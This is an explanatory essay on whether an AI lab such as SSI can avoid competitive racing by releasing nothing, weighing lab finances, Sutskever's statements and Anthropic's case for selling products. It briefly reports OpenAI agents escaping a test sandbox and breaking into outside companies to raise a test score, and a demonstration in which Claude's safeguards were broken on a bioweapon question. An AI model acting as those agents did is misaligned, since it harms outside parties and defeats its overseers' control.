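# Can an AI lab avoid the race by shipping nothing until its system is safe?

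## What it means for an AI lab to ship nothing, and what the race is

Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company aims to build a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Its founding statement describes a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. The founders say that selling nothing before then keeps the lab's work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The question is whether a lab can leave the race among AI developers this way, or whether it only gives up the income and influence that customers bring.

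A frontier lab is one that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Nearly all such labs ship, meaning they make models available to people outside the lab. Shipping includes charging for access, offering it free, and publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

### How a frontier lab spends and earns

The largest expense is compute, the hardware and running time that a lab needs to train, test or serve its models. Some of it goes to research and training. The rest goes to inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests, and that bill grows with every user. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's chips and finances, worked out the split for three developers: Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, and two much smaller Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai. Converted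 into rounded shares of total expenses, its figures look like this:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (staff and other together) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese columns come from documents the firms had to publish when they listed on the stock exchange. The Anthropic column rests on press reports of year-end projections, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for that column somewhat speculative. Even so, the table gives a fair idea of what a lab would save by having no customers. It would avoid the spending in the inference row and any marketing included in "other", but it would still pay for research compute and researchers. Anthropic's revenue more than covered its inference spending, which came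 to about 60% of revenue on the same figures.

A lab that ships nothing is less unusual in its daily work than it sounds, because most of the research compute at AI labs goes to work that never reaches a customer. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and the final run produces the model that is released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's in roughly the year after. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. These are shares of money. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs' share of the actual computation would be larger.

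Money comes in from four directions, and most labs draw on more than one.

Sales are the most visible part of the race. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and make no commitment beyond the current year or so. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply it with compute and compete with it.

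Investors fund a company's growth before it makes a profit, and in return they get a claim on the company and an interest in how it behaves. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to weigh a public purpose alongside its owners' returns. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, commits it to balancing stockholders' financial interests against its mission of responsible AI development, so those financial interests still count.

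A parent company can fund a lab as part of a larger business, as Google does with Google DeepMind and Meta does with Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and its first guess is that each company's lab gets half of its parent's share. Neither lab has to persuade outside investors to pay for its chips, but each competes for chips with its parent's other businesses.

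Donors are the remaining source of money, and the weakest one at the frontier. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a company with capped returns for investors "to pay the bills" for its compute, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, put it (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). Hetzner also noted that SSI's founders had not made clear how they would pay for their own compute.

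Releasing a model helps a lab attract both customers and investors. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) consider GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model for four months in 2025. They estimate that OpenAI spent more than twice as much on research in the four months before the launch as it earned, after inference costs, in the four months that followed. The model lost money on those terms, but they think it may still have been a sound investment, because a new model is public proof of progress, which attracts customers and helps a lab raise money for the next model. A lab that ships nothing has to persuade investors in other ways, such as through its founders' reputations or private demonstrations.

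Shipping also creates obligations that are hard to get out of. A lab reserves compute years ahead to serve its customers. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, by value, of the compute contracts in its filing, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its customers can mostly leave when they like. The commitments have worked out well so far, with revenue per dollar of compute rising from roughly 70 cents at the end of 2025 to about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. But a company in that position needs its next model to sell, which is the sort of pressure SSI's founders had in mind.

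### Four things a lab can decline to do

"Shipping nothing" could mean refusing to do any of four separate things with a model, and refusing one does not commit the lab to refusing the others.

An AI lab can decline to sell its model, but that alone changes little for the outside world, since free users can do most of what paying users can. Sevilla and colleagues attribute 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 to people who paid nothing.

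A lab can decline to release a model in any form, so that nobody outside has access. Some releases fall between this and a full public release. When OpenAI finished GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, it first gave the model only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The public got it on July 9, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Under the definition above, OpenAI had already shipped GPT-5.6 when it gave the model to those partners, though to very few people.

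A lab can decline to deploy its model internally. Internal deployment is a lab's use of its own unreleased model, most importantly to speed up its research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, which gives some idea of how much AI can do inside a lab. Anthropic also sells Claude, but a lab could use a model this way without selling it.

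Finally, it can decline to train the model at all. This is the only refusal that keeps the system from existing.

A lab could train a model able to do much of its programmers' work, yet sell nothing and give no outsider access. Its staff could use the model to write and test code for a successor, finish that work months earlier than they otherwise would have, and start training the successor on a larger cluster of chips. The lab would then be developing AI faster than before while keeping a promise to ship nothing.

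SSI has made the first two refusals, at least so far. Its founding statement contains no promise to limit internal use or training, and the founders say they plan to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI had no product but expected to multiply its compute tenfold within twelve months, following an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. Even the refusal to release may be temporary. A month after the investment, the Israeli business paper Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that a first product might be near, though no release appears to have followed by early December.

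### What the race is

In a race dynamic, each developer takes less care than it would like because it fears that a rival will get ahead. Suppose two labs would each like three more months of testing before they train their next model. If both take the time, neither falls behind, but if only one does, the other gets ahead. Neither can be sure what the other will do, so both skip the testing, although both would have preferred that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

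People inside the labs describe their position in much the same way. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They are not neutral witnesses, since this claim also excuses their employers for carrying on, but it carries some weight because they made it while asking for limits on their own work.

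Much of the argument about SSI depends on what the labs are racing for, which is less obvious. There are two prizes, and a lab can pursue either without the other.

The product race is competition for customers, revenue and investment through released models. Leads in it are short. Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months, and they compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", which has to pay for itself before something better replaces it. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion because models that run on a personal computer catch up with the frontier so quickly. A company can hardly keep its market without improving its model, so it must keep building better ones or offer better services around them. A company that offered services built on somebody else's model would be in the product race without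 training anything at the frontier.

The capability race is a competition to be first to build a much more powerful system, whether or not it is released. Winning could be worth far more than a good year's sales, because a system that does AI research well could help build its successor, which could help build the next. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by longtime AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), takes this loop to be Anthropic's core business plan. Mowshowitz finds that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this loop, and concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

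At a company like Anthropic the two races feed each other, because customers pay for the compute that trains the next model, and the next model wins more customers. SSI's plan breaks that loop by doing without customers, but that doesn't settle whether SSI is also out of the capability race. Some proposals address capability alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for labs to agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may get, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such a limit would constrain a lab with no products as much as a lab with a billion users.

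### Two meanings of "safe"

A promise to release nothing until a system is safe also depends on what "safe" means, and people in the field use the word in at least two ways.

"Safe" can mean safe against misuse, so that people with bad intentions cannot get serious help from the system. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Even if a model like that does exactly what its user asks, the user may intend harm.

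"Safe" can also mean that the system reliably does what its makers intend. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies. They did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test, not because a criminal had asked them to. Altman said the episode forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so a lab can at least sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals.

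Withholding a model prevents most misuse, as long as nobody steals it, because outsiders cannot get access to it. Withholding does much less to protect against a system that departs from its makers' intentions. OpenAI's agents, for example, did their damage during a test, with no customer involved. SSI's founding statement treats safety as a technical problem to solve alongside capabilities, but does not define safety or name a test that a system would have to pass.

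### The developers and the dispute

According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most compute are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (the maker of Grok, now called SpaceXAI). Chinese developers such as Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot follow, and several of them publish their models' weights. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI judged that any ability that appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. SSI has the ambitions of a frontier lab, but it hasn't released a model that outsiders could use to judge how close it is to the frontier.

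There are three positions on SSI's plan. Its founders argue that selling AI biases a lab's decisions towards the next release, so a lab should release nothing until it has a safe superintelligence. Defenders of selling products along the way reply that frontier research needs customers' money, and that a lab with no models in use has little influence over its rivals. Others think both sides focus on the wrong race, because a lab can stay out of the product market and still train stronger models as fast as anyone.

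They part on five points:

- Has competition for customers actually made labs less careful, or would they cut the same corners without it?
- Will investors, a parent company or donors pay for frontier research year after year with no sales to show for it?
- Do rivals change their behaviour more when a lab holds back, or when it competes with them and sets a standard they have to match?
- Can a lab make a system safe before the public has used it, or does it need iterative deployment, the release of gradually stronger models so that the lab and the public can learn from each?
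- Who can hold a lab to its promise when it has no customers to lose and outsiders cannot examine what it has built?

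## The case for releasing nothing until the system is safe

Sutskever had worked at OpenAI for almost a decade when he left in May 2024. Six months earlier, as a board member, he had joined a failed attempt to remove Altman. He and Jan Leike had also led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to keep very advanced AI under human control. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but the team sometimes struggled to get it, according to TIME. Leike also left, and wrote that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat" to "shiny products". Sutskever announced SSI a month after he left.

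Leike was a party to the dispute, so his account doesn't settle what went wrong at OpenAI. But it gives some idea of what Sutskever had seen firsthand before he decided that his next lab would have no products.

### The argument

SSI's founders have never set out their reasoning step by step. Their founding statement, Sutskever's remarks to Bloomberg in June 2024 and an interview he gave in November 2025 together support something like this:

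1. A lab that sells AI faces trade-offs between caution and competitiveness that it would not face otherwise.
2. Product work takes researchers and compute away from research.
3. A lab that sells nothing until it has a safe superintelligence avoids both problems.
4. Such a lab can therefore keep safety ahead of capability.

Sutskever's claim about trade-offs is about incentives. GZERO's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him telling Bloomberg that SSI would be "fully insulated" from the pressures of running a complicated product and from being "stuck in a competitive rat race". In his view, those pressures affect even people who care about safety as much as he does. In 2025 he said the rat race "exposes you to difficult trade-offs" but didn't name any. The closest thing to an example from his own career is probably the Superalignment team's missing compute.

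The claim about product work is that it takes resources away from research. Sutskever explained this more fully in *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that other labs raise far more money than SSI, but use much of their compute to serve users. They also need engineers and salespeople, their researchers spend time on product features, and they split what remains for research among many lines of work. The founding statement makes the same point more briefly, saying that SSI's focus means "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles".

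Sutskever made what may be a better argument elsewhere in the interview, though he didn't offer it as one for SSI. He was explaining why models do so well on hard tests and then make elementary mistakes, such as introducing a second software bug while fixing the first, then bringing back the first while fixing the second. One of his explanations concerns how researchers choose tasks for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt adjusts its later behaviour. Researchers who want their next release to score well may, without quite meaning to, choose tasks that resemble the standard tests. Sutskever compared the resulting model to a student who practises 10,000 hours for programming contests and wins them, but has a less successful career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. If he is right, launches affect what researchers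 aim for as well as how much time they have for research.

He thinks something similar happened with scaling, the practice of training ever larger models on ever more data. Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024) describes him as an early advocate of it. Companies love scaling, he told Patel, because they know roughly what they will get from more compute and data, which makes it a low-risk way to invest. Nobody can predict the return on an open-ended research problem that way. So everyone ended up doing the same thing, and there are now "more companies than ideas". A lab with no launch to prepare for can spend years on a problem that might come to nothing. SSI needs that freedom more than most. Soon after its founding, Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* described the whole plan as a bet on algorithmic breakthroughs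 that nobody had yet made.

It is less obvious how this helps safety, since researchers who are free of distractions will make faster progress on whatever they work on, including making systems more powerful. The founders seem to know this, since they write that "safety, security, and progress" all benefit from the insulation. Better research puts safety *ahead* only if safety gains more from it than capability does, or if the same discoveries improve both.

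Sutskever appears to believe that the same discoveries could make AI both safer and more capable. The founders wrote in 2024 that they approach safety and capabilities "in tandem". In the interview, his main complaint about current models is that they generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are bad at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours and can tell from the start how well it is going. Sutskever suggested that alignment (getting an AI system to want what its makers intend) might be difficult because of the same weakness. A model's grasp of human values and its pursuit of them are both fragile. A method that let machines learn as robustly as people might then also make them hold to their values in situations that nobody had tested.

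If that were true, the straight shot would make good sense, because the fastest route to a capable system would also be the route to a safe one. But it is a conjecture, and Sutskever called the questions it raises "right now still unanswerable". It could also fail if a system generalised very well about how to get things done but pursued the wrong aim. Such a system would be more dangerous than a less competent one.

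The safety argument therefore depends mostly on the incentive claim. If that claim is correct, a lab without customers has one less reason to hurry, but it still might not use the time for safety.

### What Sutskever said in November 2025

In June 2024, Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that the company "will not do anything else up until then". Seventeen months later, Patel asked him whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence.

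"Maybe," he said. He still saw a lot of merit in it, because it is "very nice to not be affected by the day-to-day market competition". But he gave two reasons why SSI might change its plan.

One reason was that superintelligence might take a long time. He called this reason pragmatic and did not elaborate, but investors who would support a lab for three years without a product might not do so for fifteen. Later in the interview, Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a human and goes on to surpass people. Sutskever said 5 to 20 years. At the far end of that range, SSI would still have nothing to sell in 2045, so by his own forecast, the long wait that he said might change the plan is quite likely.

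His other reason was that it is valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. Patel pointed out that other labs defend their releases in the same way, arguing that weaker systems give the public time to get used to AI and prepare for it. He asked why the straight shot was then SSI's default. Sutskever gave arguments for both sides. He said a lab outside the market can concentrate on research and "come out only when we are ready, and not before". But he also said people have to see powerful AI to understand it, because an essay about what AI will do may be interesting, but watching an AI do those things is "incomparable". He called this "a reason for us to not be quite straight shot".

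About ten minutes later he went further, saying that over the past year he had come to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". He hedged about what this meant for SSI, saying the change of mind "may back-propagate into the plans of our company". He thought powerful AI was hard to imagine, even for most people who build it, much as a young person can talk about being old and frail without feeling what it is like. He predicted that once AI starts to feel powerful, companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce competitors will work together on it, and governments and the public will want to act.

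Another of Sutskever's forecasts helps to explain why he cares so much about what other people can see. He expects several superintelligent systems to appear at roughly the same time, and he hopes that the first few will all care about people and other sentient beings. In that case, SSI could build its own system perfectly and things could still go badly because of someone else's. Isolation would protect SSI's work from the market, but it wouldn't make the other builders careful. Sutskever didn't connect the two points himself, but together they make a serious argument against staying out of sight.

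Patel had argued that aircraft and software became safer mainly because people used them and engineers fixed what went wrong. Sutskever also conceded that even in a straight shot "you would still do a gradual release". For him, the open question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door".

### What is left of the promise

In the interview, Sutskever discussed both releasing a system gradually and releasing weaker systems earlier. SSI could build a superintelligence, satisfy itself that the system is safe, and give it to a hundred users, then to ten thousand. This gradual release would keep the 2024 promise, because nothing would leave the lab before the safe superintelligence. Deploying AI "incrementally and in advance" would break the promise, because people would see weaker systems along the way. Sutskever treated gradual release as part of any plan, but he said only that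 his thinking had moved toward releasing earlier systems.

A less noticed part of his answer is a bigger problem for the plan to release nothing until the system is safe. He told Patel that a superintelligence would start out like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and quick but ignorant, and would go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would involve a period of trial and error, "as opposed to you dropping the finished thing".

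The promise to release nothing until the system is safe seems to assume that the system will at some point be finished, so that the lab can examine it, decide it is safe and release it. But a system that learns on the job keeps changing after release. SSI might test its 15-year-old thoroughly, send it to work in hospitals, and find a year later that it had picked up skills and habits nobody had tested. To call the system safe on the day of release, the lab would need good reason to believe it would stay safe whatever it went on to learn. That is much harder to establish, especially in a laboratory, before most of that learning has happened.

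Patel extended the idea, suggesting that if many copies of such a model worked in different jobs and pooled what they learned, the combined system might become superintelligent only after its release. Sutskever did not dispute this, and replied by discussing how fast the economy might grow. If Patel is right, a lab can't wait until it has a superintelligence before releasing anything, because the release is part of what creates the superintelligence.

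SSI's commitment is now narrower than its 2024 promise. The company does research first and sells nothing for now, but its chief executive has left open what it will release first and when. When asked how SSI would make money, he said that "the answer to that question will reveal itself".

The incentive argument still holds in a weaker form, since SSI avoids pressure from customers for as long as it has none. It could even act on Sutskever's change of mind without taking on customers, by demonstrating a system publicly instead of selling it. In *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch estimates a 30% chance that the first release will be a demonstration or research paper, the likeliest form, and a 24% chance that it will be a hosted model or access for developers, the next likeliest. Sutskever has not said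 which he would prefer.

It would be unfair to fault him for changing his mind, because his reasons are good and he gave them in public when he could have repeated the slogan. But part of the plan's appeal in 2024 was that it looked like a commitment. Commercial pressure usually takes the form of sensible reasons to release something a little sooner, and a plan that its author will revise for sensible reasons offers less protection against that pressure.

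The company's official description has not changed. In July 2026 the joint press release from SSI and NVIDIA (2026) about their deal repeated the founding statement's "straight-shot" line word for word. The line appears in the standard company description at the end of the release, so perhaps nobody thought to revise it. Either way, the chief executive allows for at least two exceptions to a written policy that has none.

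### The August 2026 rumour and the release record

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, SSI seemed about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management had invested in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the lab planned to release it in August. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), dates the remark to early August, while FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) dates it to July.

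On August 25 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name it, but his firm is an investor in SSI, and within hours people had linked his post to that company. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI news, added what he called unverified hearsay that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability of a system to keep learning after training. By the following day Globes had reported experts' accounts of how SSI's model supposedly worked, with weights that changed as it processed a document. It also quoted a University of Toronto researcher who had tried an unnamed company's model and said it knew everything the researcher had written in 15 years.

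None of this came from SSI. Baker had a financial interest in the company, and Casado and the Toronto researcher never said whose model they had used. The story was believable partly because it matched what Sutskever had told Patel about continual learning nine months earlier, but anyone who had heard the interview could have made the same guess. The public record doesn't show whether SSI planned a launch and put it off or Baker was wrong.

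SSI released no model in August, and another round of rumours in October also came to nothing. By November 26, according to FutureSearch, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months since its founding. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found no new posts on the company's updates page after the Nvidia announcement in July. In its article on the rumour, FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% in August to 3%. It gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

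The same article misdates the Patel interview to July 2026, which makes Sutskever's softer line look like preparation for an August launch. The interview came out on November 25, 2025, as *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary posted that day, confirms. Sutskever therefore said "Maybe" eight months before SSI again described itself as a straight-shot lab, and SSI has still released nothing.

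SSI has therefore kept its promise so far, despite its founder's doubts. It is hard to say how much credit it deserves for this. Holding back is a sacrifice only if a lab has a system worth releasing, and outsiders can't tell whether a lab is withholding a powerful model or hasn't managed to build one.

### What SSI has disclosed about safety

SSI has said a little about what it wants a safe system to be like, and almost nothing about how it would make one.

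In June 2024 Sutskever said that a safe superintelligence should, at a minimum, "not harm humanity at a large scale". He also wanted it to be a force for good, perhaps guided by values such as liberty and democracy. He had in mind "a giant super data center that's autonomously developing technology", a far more capable system than a chatbot. He already had a few approaches to making it safe, but SSI wasn't discussing specifics, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence* (2024). He also told Bloomberg that he meant safe "like nuclear safety" rather than "trust and safety", the name that internet companies give to content moderation. GZERO asked where this left a system that deceives its users or repeats racial prejudices without endangering humanity, a question SSI has not answered publicly.

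In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said he would like AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thinks this may be easier to achieve than AI that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient and might understand other minds with the same machinery it uses to understand its own. Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, so a system with this goal might give little weight to people. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion. He also said that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it. And he wondered whether the answer might be to avoid building the usual kind of reinforcement-learning agent, which pursues a reward single-mindedly.

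These goals and possibilities don't cover how SSI would give a system the right concerns, how it would check that it had succeeded, or what result would make it stop. When Patel asked how to make a machine learn the way people do, Sutskever said that he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". When Patel asked what distinguished SSI's way of making superintelligence go well, Sutskever cited "its technical approach" but did not describe it. The July 2026 press release mentions a "new research direction" towards AI that is powerful and "robustly aligned", and notes that Nvidia had "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research" before it invested.

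Some of this secrecy may follow from the plan itself. A lab whose safety work consists of separate tests and safeguards can publish them without revealing how it trains its models. If Sutskever is right that one discovery about generalisation would make systems both more capable and safer, SSI can't share that discovery to improve safety without also helping its rivals build more capable systems. He told Patel that a short list of ideas for companies to use when building very powerful systems would be helpful, but SSI has the most reason to withhold its own best ideas.

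Outsiders can still judge much of the case. They can look at labs that have customers and products to see whether customers make labs less careful or products slow down research. But they can't judge whether SSI is keeping safety ahead of capability, because SSI has not published its progress on either.

Sutskever's own statements don't help much either. In July 2025 he told SSI's staff and investors that "we know what to do", in a message posted on SSI's *Updates* (2025). That November he described the company as an attempt to investigate some promising ideas and "see if they are indeed promising or not". Both remarks can be true, since a team can know which experiments to run without knowing how they will turn out. But they suggest that, a year and a half after its founding, SSI still didn't know whether its route to safety would work. By July 2026 he was saying that SSI had research "worthy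 of scaling up", which implies that something had worked, but not that it had made a system safer.

Before SSI trains a much larger system on its new chips, it could publish the tests that the current one has to pass and say who will run them. This would give outsiders a first way to check whether safety is ahead of capabilities, while telling other labs very little about how SSI's systems learn.

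## The case for selling products on the way

Anthropic shares SSI's worry about commercial pressure. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. But Anthropic sells Claude, and Amodei wants it to show that a lab can "build carefully and succeed commercially". The company first explained its approach at length in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). That essay, together with what Amodei and his colleagues have said since, gives roughly this argument:

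1. The most serious safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need those models.
2. Such models cost more than donors will give.
3. A lab with customers can set standards that its rivals have to match.
4. Governments listen to the people who build frontier models.
5. If careful developers stay out, less careful ones will lead.

Only the claims about money and standards are reasons to have customers. SSI could accept everything else on the list and still sell nothing.

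### Research on the most capable models

In *Core views*, Anthropic treated AI safety as an experimental science. It argued that people who try to work out the dangers without experiments will worry about problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. It said the experiments have to use frontier models because some dangers, such as a model successfully deceiving its makers, may not exist until systems are close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to know how well a method works as models grow, because the models they most want to make safe don't exist yet. And if large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of it.

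This part of the case looks stronger now than it did in 2023. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like doing human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July are a good example, because nobody could have studied that behaviour in a 2023 chatbot.

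When Anthropic posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one commenter used the same facts to argue for stopping. Anthropic had found that models could hardly add three-digit numbers, then suddenly got 80% of the sums right when they were slightly larger. If nobody can predict when an ability will appear, the commenter argued, a prudent lab would stop scaling and work out what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Someone who returned to the thread in 2026 called this a "sad missed opportunity", because new abilities are now too fuzzy to isolate as neatly as addition. Amodei's comparison with bacteria doesn't really answer the commenter's argument, because researchers in 2023 could have tested whether they understood one model well enough to predict the next, even if they had no deception to study.

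Even if Anthropic is right that safety researchers need frontier models, it doesn't follow that they need to sell them. Anthropic explained in a footnote that researchers can't rely on another company's API, the connection that customers' software uses to send requests. They need to look inside the model and retrain it, so Anthropic has to develop models itself. That is a good reason to build a model, but a lab can look inside its own model even if no one else uses it.

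Researchers could try to get the same access inside somebody else's lab. Sutskever and Leike had it at OpenAI, but their team still struggled to get the compute it had been promised. Their experience supports Anthropic's view that the work needs an institution that can "prioritize safety" as well as train large models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began to offer a newer option, embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's. But their job is to check a lab's safety practices, and a lab that lets them in voluntarily doesn't give them control of its research budget.

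The argument for owning a frontier model holds up fairly well, but it applies to SSI as well as Anthropic, because SSI is also building its own models.

### Money

*Core views* gives no argument for selling products. Anthropic said it first kept Claude for safety research, and began deploying it once the model was less far ahead of what other developers had released. That explains why releasing Claude might do little harm, but not why Anthropic released it.

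Anthropic also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can. One commenter there asked why Anthropic had deployed Claude, since doing so seemed only to intensify the race, and said that if the purpose was to fund safety research, Anthropic should say so. Another doubted that Anthropic needed the money. A third recalled that Claude's limited release had come about two months after Anthropic's biggest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt, and about a month before Google invested in Anthropic.

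A critic on LessWrong, trying to see things from Anthropic's side, gave the clearest statement of the money argument in these discussions. The critic wrote that large models are very expensive and the money has to come from somewhere, so some releases and some deals with big technology companies "seem necessary".

Frontier models certainly cost more than donors can pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, although part of that is for serving customers. But investors or a parent company might still fund a lab that sells nothing. Sales may be necessary even so, but a defender of selling has to add that investors will eventually lose patience with a lab that has none.

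### The race to the top

Amodei calls the claim about standards the "Race to the Top". In his fullest account of it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says it means showing that responsible practices are possible, then using "market-like forces" to get the rest of the industry to adopt them. He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

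Amodei's main example is about hiring. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei then asks the new employee to tell the other companies why they were turned down. Once a few people have done this, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice, "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee AI better if it has seen a detailed analysis of the risks.

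Very little of this depends on having customers. Without selling anything, SSI could adopt a strict rule for testing its models, announce it, and hire people away from labs that had no such rule. It could also publish its safety techniques. It would have to be much less secretive than it is now to do these things.

What sales add, I think, is proof that caution is affordable.

If Anthropic delays a product or adds a safeguard that annoys its users, and still makes money, it shows rivals that a company with customers can take such steps. Anthropic hinted at this in 2023, when it wrote that other developers might invest more in safety if they saw that alignment research made models more valuable. If SSI refuses to release a model, rivals can reply that this was easy for a company with no customers to lose. Some safety practices also make sense only in a product, such as filters that stop users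 from getting help with a biological weapon.

Customers reward speed and ability as well as care, but they can judge speed and ability much more easily. Amodei accepts that competition also pushes companies to be less careful, and calls that force "very real". He thinks the Race to the Top is a powerful way to counteract it, but his evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he runs the company that the theory is meant to justify. He also admits that the strategy works better for a leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

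In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he objects that Anthropic is currently winning that race, with a share offering on the way and a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. The leading company may know more than anyone about how to slow the race, but it also has the most to lose from doing so.

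### Advice to governments

In the LessWrong thread, Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team in 2023, described the team's work. It briefed officials on how AI systems change as they grow, pushed for better ways to measure their safety, and tried to accept every request for a meeting, however junior the official. Clark expected that, as the stakes rose, policymakers would give more weight to labs that had "showed up" before it was in their interest. When he demonstrated Claude to members of Congress, he also broke its safeguards in front of them, getting it to go along with a question about making rabies airborne.

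That is a memorable way to make the point, but it required a capable model and someone who understood it, not customers. Clark attributed his team's influence to giving officials useful advice early and often, which a lab with no products could also do.

Selling to a government can even make a lab's position worse. The lab can set terms for how its products are used, but the government can punish it for insisting on them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes what happened after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the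 designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned in its share-offering documents that the dispute could deter other customers.

Anthropic has had some success as well. Amodei says that after it committed to embedded evaluators, a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. He doesn't show that Anthropic's example caused this, but it is the sort of result Clark hoped for.

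### "Someone else will build it"

The last claim is probably what persuades most people. If AI is coming anyway, it seems better for careful people to be among those building it. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

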